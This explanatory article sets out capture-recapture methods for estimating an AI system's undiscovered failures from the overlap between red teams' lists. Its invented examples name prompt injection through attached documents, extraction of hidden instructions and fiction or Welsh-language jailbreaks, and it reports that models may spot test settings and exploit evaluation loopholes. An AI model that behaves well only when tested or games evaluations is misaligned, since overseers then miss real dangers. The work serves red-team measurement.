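# Estimating how many failures an AI system has from the overlap between red teams

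## What is being counted, and when are two findings the same failure?

Red-teaming an AI system means searching, by hand or with programs, for inputs or situations in which it fails. Suppose two red teams have each spent a month testing the same system and listed the failures they found. The company must now decide whether to release the system or pay for another month of testing, and that decision depends on what both teams missed. Statistical methods called capture-recapture estimate the number of missed failures from the overlap between the lists. If the second team mostly found the same failures as the first, there are probably few left, but if the lists share almost no entries, there are probably many more. Measuring the overlap requires deciding which entries on the two lists are the same failure, and with AI systems reasonable people will disagree about that.

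The term "red team" came to AI from military war games by way of cybersecurity, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. In a typical AI exercise, testers receive a description of what the model must not do and try different prompting strategies to make it do so. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the main aim is coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of the system's "harm surface". A list of findings cannot show how much of that surface the testers reached. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that reliable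 testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Red-teamers who report a number often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour, and they treat it as an estimate of a probability that depends on the attacker's goals and methods. This rate does not determine the number of failures. If 400 of 1,000 prompts succeed against a system, its rate is 40 percent, but all 400 may exploit a single weakness, such as a readiness to answer anything inside a piece of fiction. The system then has one known failure, and one repair would bring the rate to zero. A second system that fails on only 10 of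 the 1,000 prompts, for ten unrelated reasons, has ten known failures and a rate of 1 percent. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a count with its "discovery rate", the number of unique validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time, however many prompts the search used.

The counting method comes from biology. In 1896 the Danish biologist Johannes Petersen used it to estimate a population of plaice. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains the procedure with frogs in a pond. You catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch a week later and see what share is marked. Statisticians have applied the same reasoning to people whom a census missed. In 1993 Vander Wiel and Votta brought it to software engineering, applying it to design reviews at Bell Labs. Several reviewers prepared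 for the same review in parallel, with the design as the pond and its flaws as the frogs. Until then Bell Labs had relied on a quota, which set a minimum and maximum number of faults each reviewer should report per page of the design document. Geer, a security researcher, proposed commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of one target, and he knew of nobody who had applied the technique to undiscovered vulnerabilities.

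Related methods have since reached AI research. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many useful prompt fragments its search had missed. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) modelled how repeated runs of coding agents (language models that read and write software) report some bugs repeatedly and others only once. Neither group was counting an AI system's failures, but both had to decide when two findings were the same, and their solutions partly apply here.

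### The terms of the count

The unit being counted is the *failure*, one distinct way in which a system goes wrong. Each failure counts once, however many inputs trigger it. A *failure instance* is one recorded occurrence of a failure, such as a prompt, a bad output or a log entry. A *tester* is one independent search of the system by a team, a person or one run of an automated tool. Two people who regularly share notes count as one tester because their searches are not independent.

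Once someone has sorted the instances into failures, the results fit into a *detection table*, with a row for each failure and a column for each tester. The invented table below is for an assistant that answers a shop's customer email. A 1 means the tester found the failure.

| Failure | Tester A | Tester B | Tester C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1. Reveals its hidden instructions to a customer who wants them translated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
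| F2. Obeys commands hidden in an attached document | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F3. Pays a refund twice when a customer resends the same email | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F4. Gives a customer's address to anyone claiming to be a courier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F5. Invents a warranty clause when a customer cites a made-up law | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testers A and B both found F1 and F2, so their *overlap* is two; A and C share only F1. F3 and F5 are *singletons*, failures that exactly one tester found. F2 and F4 are *doubletons*, failures that exactly two testers found. The table has no row of three zeros because testers can't record a failure that none of them found. The goal is to estimate how many such rows are missing.

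The *detectability* of a failure is the probability that a given tester finds it, and differences in detectability between failures are called *heterogeneity*. F1 may be a trick that every red-teamer tries early, while F3 needs someone who happens to send the same email twice. Failures that no tester can find form a *blind spot*. If a model recognised tests and behaved well in them, a possibility that worries Bengio and colleagues, all the testers could miss the same failures, and the overlap between their lists would not reveal this.

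In its basic form, the method also requires a *closed population*, a set of failures that stays the same during testing. AI products can easily break this condition. CSET describes a red-teaming exercise as capturing the model's state at a particular moment, and lists changes to the model and its guardrails among the reasons results shift over time. If the developer repairs F2 after tester A reports it and before tester B begins, B cannot find it and gets a 0 in the table for reasons unrelated to skill. Paina and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every coding agent the same copy of each project's code, frozen as of 1 January 2025.

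None of these definitions specifies what counts as going wrong, which CSET lists among the field's open questions. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criteria, a precise statement of which outputs are undesirable, from the judge, the person or program that applies those criteria, often badly. If tester A counts an impolite answer as a failure and tester B does not, B will leave a 0 in that row even though B overlooked nothing. The testers therefore need to agree on the criteria before they start.

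### One failure or several

A tester who finds that a model will discuss anything in a short story can write a thousand successful prompts in an afternoon, and almost everyone would call that one failure. Findings that are alike in one respect and different in another are harder to count. Here are six invented failure instances from a pharmacy's chatbot, three from each of two testers.

| Instance | How the tester asked | What the chatbot gave away |
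|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a short story | How to forge a prescription |
| A2 | Inside the same story, with the characters renamed | How to forge a prescription |
| A3 | Plainly, in Welsh | How to forge a prescription |
| B1 | Inside a film script | How to forge a prescription |
| B2 | Plainly, in Welsh | Another patient's records |
| B3 | Inside a different film script | Another patient's records |

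The number of failures depends on the grain, that is, on how much two instances must have in common before they count as one.

| Grouped by | Distinct failures | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Meaning | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harm | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Root cause | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Grouping by wording merges only A1 and A2, which are near copies. A program can do it with little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it treats paraphrases as different. For each of five tasks, Spangher and colleagues collected 180 prompt fragments in three separate rounds of 60, and merged fragments whose word overlap (shared words divided by all the distinct words in the pair) passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, nearly every fragment was its own kind, and the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next draw would be something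 new, stayed near 1. With the threshold at 0.25, the same fragments gave bounded estimates, from about 191 kinds for one task to about 550 for another. They attribute this to paraphrases that a reader would merge but the program keeps separate, which inflate the number of items seen once. Prompt fragments are not failures, but the same thing can happen with red-team findings, because they too can describe one thing in many ways.

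Grouping by meaning adds B1 to the group, because a story and a film script are both fiction and the request is the same. A program usually does this with embeddings, numerical representations of text in which similar meanings lie close together. Someone still has to choose how close two findings must be to count as the same failure.

Grouping by harm suits a company whose policies are lists of forbidden outcomes, but it hides remaining work. Under this grouping, A1 and A3 are one failure, even though the chatbot will still explain forgery in Welsh after a developer closes the fiction loophole.

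Grouping the findings by root cause gives a different pair of failures. On a natural reading, the chatbot refuses less reliably in fiction, and its training to refuse does not extend to Welsh. Two findings usually count as having the same root cause if one repair would remove both. By that test the two testers found the same two failures, which suggests that they are near the end of the search, whereas grouping by wording gives no overlap and suggests that they have barely begun. Grouping by harm also gives a total of two failures, but it gives a different answer about which tester found which.

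Software security has also had to decide when two reports describe the same problem. The CVE Program assigns public identifiers to known vulnerabilities, and MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* give two reasons for counting them carefully: a single vulnerability can receive duplicate identifiers, and a report can combine several separate problems. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed assigning identifiers by "independently fixable" vulnerabilities instead of by vulnerability type, which is a move towards the repair test. A later version of the rules, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, prescribes a single identifier for products that are vulnerable because they share the same code, and recommends separate identifiers when the assigning body is uncertain whether they do. That default is sensible for a catalogue, but in a detection table, splitting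 doubtful cases turns shared findings into singletons, so the estimate needs its own rule for them.

The repair test is harder to apply to a language model than to ordinary software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as failing to clean input data, while the reason an AI system failed is often hard to understand. "Repair" is also ambiguous. Retraining the pharmacy chatbot on fictional requests would remove A1, A2, B1 and B3. A filter that blocks any output about forging prescriptions would remove A1, A2, A3 and B1, and the count would then follow the grouping by harm. Switching the chatbot off would remove every failure. The test gives a usable answer only when the people counting have said what kind of repair they mean. A reasonable choice is the narrowest repair the developer would really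 make.

Counting the repairs a developer has shipped does not help either. Geer warned that one apparent patch may fix several flaws, and Paina and colleagues found this in their data. They extracted 4,763 candidate bugs from 4,296 bug-fixing code changes, counting bugs separately when they did not share a root cause.

For deciding whether to test further, grouping findings by root cause is probably best, because the developer's remaining work consists of repairs. Someone who only wants to know whether any route to forged prescriptions remains might prefer to group by harm. Either choice is defensible as long as the people counting make it before they see the overlap and apply it equally to all testers.

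### Failures that appear only in some attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a bad output on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. The count therefore needs a *reproduction rule*, which sets how many times to rerun a reported prompt and how many of those runs must produce a bad output before the finding gets a row in the table.

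The number of attempts and the number of bad outputs required both affect which failures are counted. Suppose a prompt sets off a failure in 5 percent of attempts. Over twenty attempts, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the rule requires at least two, the chance drops to about 26 percent. A lenient rule lets in flukes and mistakes by the judge, which tend to be recorded as singletons because other testers are unlikely to repeat them. A strict rule excludes some real failures because they are rare. Whatever the rule, the estimated total covers only failures that recur often enough to pass it.

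Sampling settings can also affect which failures testers find. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts and found that sampling each one repeatedly changed the attack success rate. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The average success rate for a single response stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied. Two testers using different temperatures could therefore report similar success rates but disagree about which prompts fail.

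*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a reporting template for exercises that found nothing, and much of it suits a count of failures too. Under the template, evaluators must name the trial unit (a prompt, a whole campaign or a replication), count events in that same unit and state how many outputs they generated per prompt. Repeated outputs from one prompt are not independent evidence, so the template includes a formula for the effective sample size, n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the nominal number of trials, m the number of outputs per prompt and ρ the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. With 1,000 outputs, ten per prompt, and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 122.

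The same rule should apply to every candidate. If tester A reran every prompt fifty times and tester B ran each one once, some of B's recorded misses are due to too few attempts. A third party can even out the confirmation step by rerunning every reported prompt the same number of times, but this doesn't correct the initial search, in which B may never have noticed the failure. The stated rule is also worth checking against what was actually done. Spangher and colleagues write in their main text that they admit a prompt fragment to the pool only if it has a repeatable effect. But in an appendix that they corrected against their code, they report that every candidate entered the pool and that they tested for a stable effect only later.

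### Matching findings by the thousand

A person can sort six instances by hand, but comparing every pair among several thousand is impractical. Paina and colleagues built the most carefully documented alternative among the works discussed here for PROBE, a benchmark of 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. They needed to know which of a coding agent's findings matched those bugs in order to score the agent, and which findings matched one another in order to study repeated runs.

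Their method first uses a rule-based filter to compute six measures of similarity for each pair of findings, including whether the two point to overlapping lines of code, how similar their descriptions are in meaning, and how many rare identifiers they share. Any pair that reaches the threshold on at least one measure then goes to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with both descriptions and their code. The model is prompted to apply the repair test by deciding whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other.

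The researchers checked the method on 307 findings from three projects, among which experts had validated 67 matches. The findings formed 17,177 pairs within projects, and the filter passed 2.7 percent of these, including all the true matches. This is weaker evidence for the filter because the researchers had partly tuned one of its thresholds on the same three projects, but it also kept 472 of 474 duplicates among separate pairs from all 20 projects. Over five runs, the model's precision (the share of its declared matches that were correct) averaged 98.8 percent, and its recall (the share of the true matches that it found) averaged 97.6 percent. All the errors involved three pairs for which it is debatable whether one fix would resolve both findings, so they may reflect ambiguity in the definition as much as a weakness in the model.

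The procedure reduced 27,737 findings from ten runs of one agent to 7,472 distinct ones. Judging 180,287 pairs cost $1,007. Treating each run as a tester gives a detection table with 7,472 rows and ten columns. Some of those rows should not be counted as failures, because across the agents the researchers checked, only about 85 percent of findings turned out to be real bugs.

The number of rows can be wrong even when pairs are matched accurately, because matches are not transitive. A can match B and B can match C while A and C differ. Suppose one tester reports that a chatbot's safeguards fail in Welsh, another that they fail in Yoruba, and a third that they fail in every language except English. Fixing the third failure would also fix the other two, so both match it, but fixing Welsh alone would do nothing for Yoruba. Paina and colleagues merge all findings connected by a chain of matches,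 which would turn these three into one row. Because matches are not transitive, they validated individual pairs and not the merged groups, so their percentages do not measure errors introduced by merging. Such errors affect the estimate, since a false match between two testers' findings raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total, while a missed match does the reverse.

The figures also come from software bugs, which can be traced to a place in the code. Of the six measures in the filter, only the one that compares titles and descriptions works without code, and the model that judges the pairs is given the faulty lines. A finding about a chatbot consists of a prompt, an output and perhaps a tester's guess at the cause. The two-step design should still work for such findings, but it could be much less accurate, and anyone who uses it for red teaming would need their own sample of expert-labelled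 pairs to measure its accuracy.

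## How does the overlap between testers give an estimate of the total?

Once someone has matched the findings of two testers, estimating the total takes three numbers: how many failures each tester found and how many they both found. Suppose team 1 and team 2 have each found 70 failures in the same model, and 37 of these are on both lists. Together they have found 70 + 70 − 37 = 103 distinct failures. (The teams and their figures are invented, and the results are plain arithmetic.)

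Team 1's list corresponds to the marked frogs. Team 2 found 37 of those 70 failures, or about 53 percent. If team 2 finds failures in general at the same rate as it found the ones on team 1's list, then its own 70 findings are about 53 percent of all the failures. The total would be 70 / 0.53, or about 132, which leaves about 29 failures that neither team found.

Write n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists, m for the overlap and N for the total. The reasoning says that m / n₁ = n₂ / N, and rearranging gives

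N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 70 × 70 / 37 ≈ 132.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Petersen had used it for fish before the ornithologist Frederick Lincoln derived it again in 1930 to count North American waterfowl from banded birds (Dettloff, *Assessment of bias and precision among simple closed population mark-recapture estimators*). The idea of treating one software tester's findings as the marked animals predates the Bell Labs work on design reviews. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*) trace it to a 1973 proposal by Basin.

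Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* derives the same formula from the testers' success rates. If a product has B bugs and two groups independently find shares x and y of them, their lists contain xB and yB bugs, with xyB in common. Multiplying the two lengths and dividing by the overlap gives B. The post interprets the total as the number of bugs that current methods would find if testing continued indefinitely. N therefore excludes failures that those methods can't find, however large the overlap.

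We can also directly calculate how many failures neither team found. Team 2 caught 37 of the failures that team 1 found and missed the other 33. It also caught 33 failures that team 1 missed. If team 2 caught the same proportion of the failures team 1 missed as of the failures team 1 found, then both teams missed 33 × 33 / 37, or about 29.

### Small lists and the margin of error

With short lists the formula is erratic. Two teams that find eight failures each get a total of 32 if they share two and 64 if they share one. If they share none, the formula divides by zero. In 1951 Chapman proposed a version that avoids this:

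N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

For the 70-failure lists it gives 71 × 71 / 38 − 1 = 131.7, almost the same as before. For the lists of eight it gives 26, 39.5 and 80 as the overlap falls from two to one to zero. The estimate of 80 is finite, but it is the highest that two lists of eight can produce, whether the model has 100 failures or 10,000.

Dettloff compared the estimators by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples at each sample size from simulated populations of known size. On average, the Lincoln-Petersen estimates were too low for very small samples and too high for an intermediate range of sizes. Chapman's estimates were also too low for very small samples, but they rose toward the true total without exceeding it as the samples grew, and they varied less. Earlier statisticians had shown that Chapman's estimator has no bias when n₁ + n₂ is at least N, and a bias below 2 percent when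 √(n₁n₂) is at least 2√N. Two lists of 70 meet the second condition for any total up to 1,225, while two lists of 10 meet it only up to 25. Dettloff admits that the rule is paradoxical, since it depends on the total being estimated, but recommends it as a guard against absurdly small samples. These results hold only when every assumption of the method is true.

The variance formula for Chapman's estimator, as R Documentation's *vChapman {recapr}* gives it, is

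(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)].

The estimated variance here is 97.5, so the standard error is its square root, 9.9. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate of 131.7, from about 112 to 151.

An interval of that kind extends equally far above and below the estimate, even though losing eight shared failures would raise the estimate much more than gaining eight would lower it. Dettloff warns that such intervals contain the true total less often than they should, and describes a remedy for which Tyers provides software in *Two Event Mark-Recapture Experiment*. The program redraws the overlap thousands of times, giving each of team 2's 70 findings a 37-in-70 chance of being on team 1's list, and recalculates the total each time. The middle 95 percent of the results would run from about 109 to 167. Both intervals account only for chance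 in what the teams found, so if an assumption is false, the whole interval can be too high or too low.

### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that the set of failures stays fixed during testing, that findings are matched correctly between teams, that at least one team is equally likely to find any of the failures, and that the two teams' findings are independent. Whoever runs the exercise can't check these assumptions from the three counts (each team's findings and the overlap), because estimating the total and the two teams' success rates takes all three. They have to judge the assumptions from how the teams worked.

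A closed population is fairly easy to arrange for software inspection, because everyone reads the same document, but a deployed model requires a frozen copy or at least good records. Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, define closure as the absence of *unknown* changes, so a logged repair does no harm if the analyst allows for it. Suppose the developer fixed ten of team 1's 70 failures before team 2 began, and team 2 then found 65 failures, including 32 of the 60 still on team 1's list. Ignoring the repairs gives an estimate of 70 × 65 / 32, or 142. Leaving out the ten fixed failures gives 60 × 65 / 32, or 122, and adding them back gives 132. An unrecorded update is worse, because if some failures disappear and new ones appear during the study, the estimate is on average too high for both the beginning and the end.

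Matching is correct when whoever compares the lists recognises every shared failure and never pairs two different ones. Otis and colleagues worry about animals losing their tags, because a recaptured animal then looks new and the estimate comes out too high. The same error occurs in red-teaming when two teams describe a failure so differently that nobody recognises it as the same one. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues studied, one defect could show up in several places in a document, so two people merged the inspectors' lists by hand to avoid counting it twice.

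The formula works even if only one team is equally likely to find every failure. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) states that the chances of inclusion must be constant on one list, or at least uncorrelated between the lists. Suppose team 1 is made up of beginners who found only obvious failures, while team 2 has a 53 percent chance of finding any failure, obvious or obscure. Team 2 will still find about 53 percent of team 1's list, which is also its share of the total, so the formula works. But this is hard for a real team to achieve, because it would have to be as likely to notice a double refund triggered by a resent email as a trick that every red-teamer tries on the first morning.

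The most obvious way independence fails is *direct dependence*, where one tester finding a failure changes another tester's chance of finding it. If team 1 passes its notes to team 2, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. Telling team 2 to skip everything team 1 has reported shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate, and a bounty that pays only for new findings might do the same. Similarly, Briand and colleagues say that inspectors find more defects in common when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise. Keeping the teams and their notes separate deals with direct dependence, but not with failures that are easy for both teams to find.

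Račinskij's remaining condition is that every entry on the teams' lists is a real member of the population, in this case a real failure. Automated red-teaming can violate this condition. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Suppose each team's list had 70 real failures and ten spurious entries, with no spurious entries in common. The overlap would still be 37, and the estimate would be 80 × 80 / 37, or 173. If both teams used the same faulty scorer and it gave them the same ten spurious entries, the overlap would be 47 and the estimate 136, which looks reassuring but includes ten failures that do not exist. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* estimates its false-positive rate by having experts audit a sample of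 the findings, and a similar audit of both lists would be sensible before calculating a total.

### What matching errors do to the estimate

Matching errors change only m, not n₁ or n₂, as Račinskij points out, so their effect is easy to calculate. The figures below are averages, so some are fractions.

| Matching | Overlap counted | Distinct failures counted | Estimated total | Estimated number not found |
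|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37 | 103 | 132 | 29 |
| 10% of true matches missed | 33.3 | 106.7 | 147 | 40 |
| 30% of true matches missed | 25.9 | 114.1 | 189 | 75 |
| 10% of team 1's 33 unshared failures wrongly matched | 40.3 | 99.7 | 122 | 22 |

A company deciding whether to pay for more testing will look at the last column, the number of failures apparently left to find. Missing 30 percent of the matches raises the total by 43 percent but multiplies the number apparently left by two and a half. At the 97.6 percent recall that Paina and colleagues measured for software bugs, the total would be about 136, which would be a tolerable error if a program could match chatbot failures that well.

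Missed matches raise the estimate and false matches lower it, so the two kinds of error can cancel. If 10 percent of the true matches were missed and 10 percent of team 1's unshared failures were wrongly matched, the overlap would be 36.6 and the estimate 134, close to the correct figure despite about seven mistakes.

Račinskij corrects the overlap by rechecking a sample by hand and scaling up the errors. Suppose a hurried comparison of the lists found only 30 shared failures, which gives a total of 163. A reviewer rechecks 20 of team 1's 70 entries and finds two missed matches and no false ones. Scaling two in 20 up to the full list gives seven missed matches, so the corrected overlap is 37 and the total is 132 again. In Račinskij's simulations, which rechecked 10 or 20 percent of one list, the correction removed nearly all the bias but increased the standard error. He puts the increase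 at two to three times, though the ratios in his table run from just under two to just over five. Red teams' lists are short enough that it would make sense to recheck every entry.

Some methods don't require matches to be checked by hand. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) estimates matching accuracy from the number of links each record has. Its method requires the decision to link two records to depend only on those two, which rules out merging findings through a chain of matches. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2011) estimates the matches and the population size together, so the uncertainty of the total includes doubt about which records match. This is attractive in principle for red-teaming, because doubt about whether two findings match often comes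 from how a failure is defined, as with a failure "in Welsh" and a failure "in every language except English".

### More than two testers

Suppose three more teams search the same frozen model and each also finds 70 failures. The five lists together contain 350 detections of 140 distinct failures. That is already more than the total of 132 estimated from the first two teams, but within the 112 to 151 interval.

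S is the number of distinct failures found, k the number of testers, f₁ the number of singletons and f₂ the number of doubletons. The unknown is f₀, the number of failures that no tester found.

| Found by exactly | 1 team | 2 teams | 3 teams | 4 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the detection table | 40 | 30 | 37 | 26 | 7 |
| Failures if all were equally detectable | 25 | 47 | 44 | 20 | 4 |

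The simplest way to use all five lists is to assume that every team has the same chance p of finding every failure. Then all k teams miss a given failure with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The same expression applies to a single prompt sampled many times, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses it to explain why a prompt that has produced no failure may still have a failure probability above zero. *Capture Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) gives the intuition for estimating p, which is that you can see how often you missed the animals you did catch.

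The average failure in the table was found by 2.5 of the five teams, which suggests a p of 0.5. This is slightly too high because the average leaves out failures that no team found. To correct it, two equations can be solved together. The expected number of detections, N × 5 × p, should equal 350, and the expected number of distinct failures, N × [1 − (1 − p)⁵], should equal 140. The solution is a p of about 0.48 and an N of about 145.5, so only five or six failures would remain undiscovered.

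The second row of the table gives a reason to doubt that all failures are equally detectable. If they were, we would expect about 25 singletons, but there are 40. The number of failures found by four or five teams is also higher than expected. Some failures seem to be harder to find than others, and the hard ones are the most likely to be missing from the table.

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, proposed using only the failures that came closest to being missed, the singletons and doubletons. In the form with a correction for the number of testers, the estimator is

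N = S + [(k − 1) / k] × f₁² / (2f₂).

The equal-detectability model shows where this comes from. Under that model the expected counts are

- f₀ = N(1 − p)ᵏ
- f₁ = Nkp(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹
- f₂ = N[k(k − 1) / 2]p²(1 − p)ᵏ⁻²

Dividing the square of the expected number of singletons by twice the expected number of doubletons cancels the p² and leaves f₀ × k / (k − 1). Multiplying that by (k − 1) / k gives f₀, the expected number of failures that nobody found. We can therefore estimate f₀ from the singleton and doubleton counts. If singletons greatly outnumber doubletons, many failures probably remain. In the example, the estimated total is 140 + 0.8 × 1,600 / 60, or about 161.

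Both this estimate and the 145.5 can be derived by assuming that all failures are equally easy to detect. They differ by 16 because the 145.5 also depends on the failures that three, four or five teams found. Those failures show how easily teams find the easy ones, which is little help in estimating how many failures every team missed. Chao's own derivation allows each failure to have a different detectability, and its result is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on the total.

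Her original formula had no (k − 1) / k factor because she assumed many trapping occasions with a small chance of capture on each. That formula gives 167 for the five lists. She recommended an interval based on the logarithm of the number not found, which here runs from about 152 to 198 and can never fall below the 140 already found. The factor matters more with fewer testers. For teams 1 and 2 alone, the estimate is 162 without it and 132 with it, and 132 is exactly the Lincoln-Petersen figure. With the factor included, the two estimators agree whenever there are two lists of the same length.

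The Lincoln-Petersen and Chao estimators can disagree badly when one team finds many more failures than the other. If one team found 100 failures and the other 40, with 30 in common, Lincoln-Petersen would give a total of 133 and Chao's estimator 163. Chao's model lets failures differ in how easy they are to find but assumes the testers are equally good, so the extra failures that only the stronger team found wrongly raise its estimate of how many remain hidden.

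Chao's estimator works wherever someone can count repeats. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) asked a language model the same question about oil producers fifteen times and sorted the answers into six meanings, of which three appeared once, two appeared twice and one appeared eight times. The estimator adds 9 / 4 to the six observed meanings, which gives about eight in total, so about two were still unseen. The paper's goal was to predict how many new meanings the next five answers would bring, and it found Chao's estimator too high for that purpose because it estimates the total. Likewise, an estimate of 21 undiscovered failures does not mean that one more red team would find all 21.

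The *jackknife*, a general technique for reducing bias, starts from a different question: how much would the testers have missed if there had been fewer of them? *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978) introduced it to capture-recapture. Leave out one of the five teams and the failures that only that team found disappear from the table. There are 40 singletons and five teams, so on average eight disappear. Averaging over every possible choice of teams gives this curve:

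| Number of teams | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct failures found | 70 | 103 | 121 | 132 | 140 |

The first-order jackknife assumes that the number still missing shrinks in proportion to 1 / k. If five teams leave a / 5 failures unfound and four leave a / 4, the difference between them is a / 20. That difference was eight, so a is 160, and five teams have left 32 unfound. The general formula is

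N = S + [(k − 1) / k] × f₁,

which gives 172.

The second-order version leaves out pairs of teams as well, so it also takes account of how quickly the curve is flattening:

N = S + [(2k − 3) / k] × f₁ − [(k − 2)² / (k(k − 1))] × f₂.

In the example, the second-order estimate is 140 + 56 − 13.5, or about 183. It is higher than the first-order estimate because the number of new failures per added team falls more slowly than the 1 / k rule implies. Going from three teams to four added 11 failures on average, and going from four to five added eight. *Robust Estimation of Population Size When Capture Probabilities Vary Among Animals* (Burnham and Overton, 1979) continues to higher orders and selects one of the resulting estimates. Higher orders follow the curve more closely, but they depend more on small differences between counts, which may be due to chance.

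| Estimator | Estimated total | Estimated number not found |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detectability | 145.5 | 5.5 |
| Chao, with the correction for k | 161.3 | 21.3 |
| First-order jackknife | 172 | 32 |
| Second-order jackknife | 182.5 | 42.5 |

All four rows describe the same 140 failures. The estimated number left varies almost eightfold because each method rests on a different assumption about how the pattern of detections extends to failures that no tester found. An analyst who picks an estimator after seeing all four results can therefore largely choose the answer. Software testers face the same choice of estimator in fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with large numbers of generated inputs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) compares twelve estimators, including versions of Chao's and both orders of the jackknife. Only trials on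 populations of known size can show which assumption tends to be best.

The example is also simpler than a real exercise, because all five teams found the same number of failures. Briand and colleagues classify the models by whether they allow for differences in testers' skill, in how easy failures are to find, or both. Lincoln-Petersen lets testers differ but treats all failures alike, while the jackknife and the version of Chao's estimator used here do the reverse. Another estimator by Chao allows for both by multiplying a tester's general ability by a failure's general ease of discovery, but it doesn't account for specialists. If one team knows cybersecurity and another knows medicine, a single number for each team's ability can't describe which failures it is likely to find.

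## Why does correlated detection bias the estimate?

The two lists of 70 come from an invented model that has 200 failures, not the estimated 132. The two intervals from the earlier calculation ended at 151 and 167, so both miss the true total. Half the failures are easy to find, with a detectability of 0.6 for each team, and half are hard, with a detectability of 0.1. The teams worked independently, nobody changed the model during testing, and whoever matched the findings made no mistakes.

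| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the model | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by team 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by team 2 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by both | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Found by neither | 16 | 81 | 97 |

The formula put the number that neither team found at 29. The real number is 97, and 81 of those are hard.

Team 1's list serves as the marked sample, and it contains too many easy failures to be representative. Easy failures make up half of the failures in the model but 86 percent of the list. Team 2 is good at finding easy failures, so it found 53 percent of the list. Of the 130 failures that team 1 missed, 90 are hard, and team 2 found only 33 of the 130, or 25 percent. The Lincoln-Petersen formula assumes that team 2 found 53 percent of this group too, so it gives an estimate of only 62 failures missed by team 1. Two teams can therefore look thorough because they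 keep finding the same easy failures, even if both have found few of the hard ones.

This error is called *correlation bias*, and in this example it comes entirely from heterogeneity. A larger sample doesn't remove it. In a model with 2,000 failures in the same proportions, two lists of 700 would share about 370. Chapman's formula would give a total of 1,324, with a 95 percent interval from 1,260 to 1,387. The interval is narrower relative to the total, but it still excludes the true value of 2,000.

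### The size of the bias

Let p₁ and p₂ be the detectability of a failure for team 1 and team 2, and let E[ ] mean the average over all the failures in the model, found or not. When there are many failures, the three counts settle close to their expected values:

- n₁ ≈ N × E[p₁]
- n₂ ≈ N × E[p₂]
- m ≈ N × E[p₁p₂]

The last line holds because the teams work independently, so both find a given failure with probability p₁ × p₂. Putting the three counts into n₁ × n₂ / m gives

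N × E[p₁] × E[p₂] / E[p₁p₂].

The *covariance* of p₁ and p₂ is E[p₁p₂] − E[p₁] × E[p₂]. It is positive when the failures that one team finds easily also tend to be easy for the other, and negative when they tend to be hard for the other. Replacing E[p₁p₂] with the product of the averages plus the covariance shows what the estimate tends to in large samples:

N / (1 + Cov(p₁, p₂) / (E[p₁] × E[p₂])).

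A positive covariance therefore makes the estimate too low and a negative one makes it too high. If each failure is equally detectable for both teams, the covariance is simply the variance of p. The fraction is then the variance divided by the squared mean, which is the square of the coefficient of variation (CV), and the estimate tends to

N / (1 + CV²).

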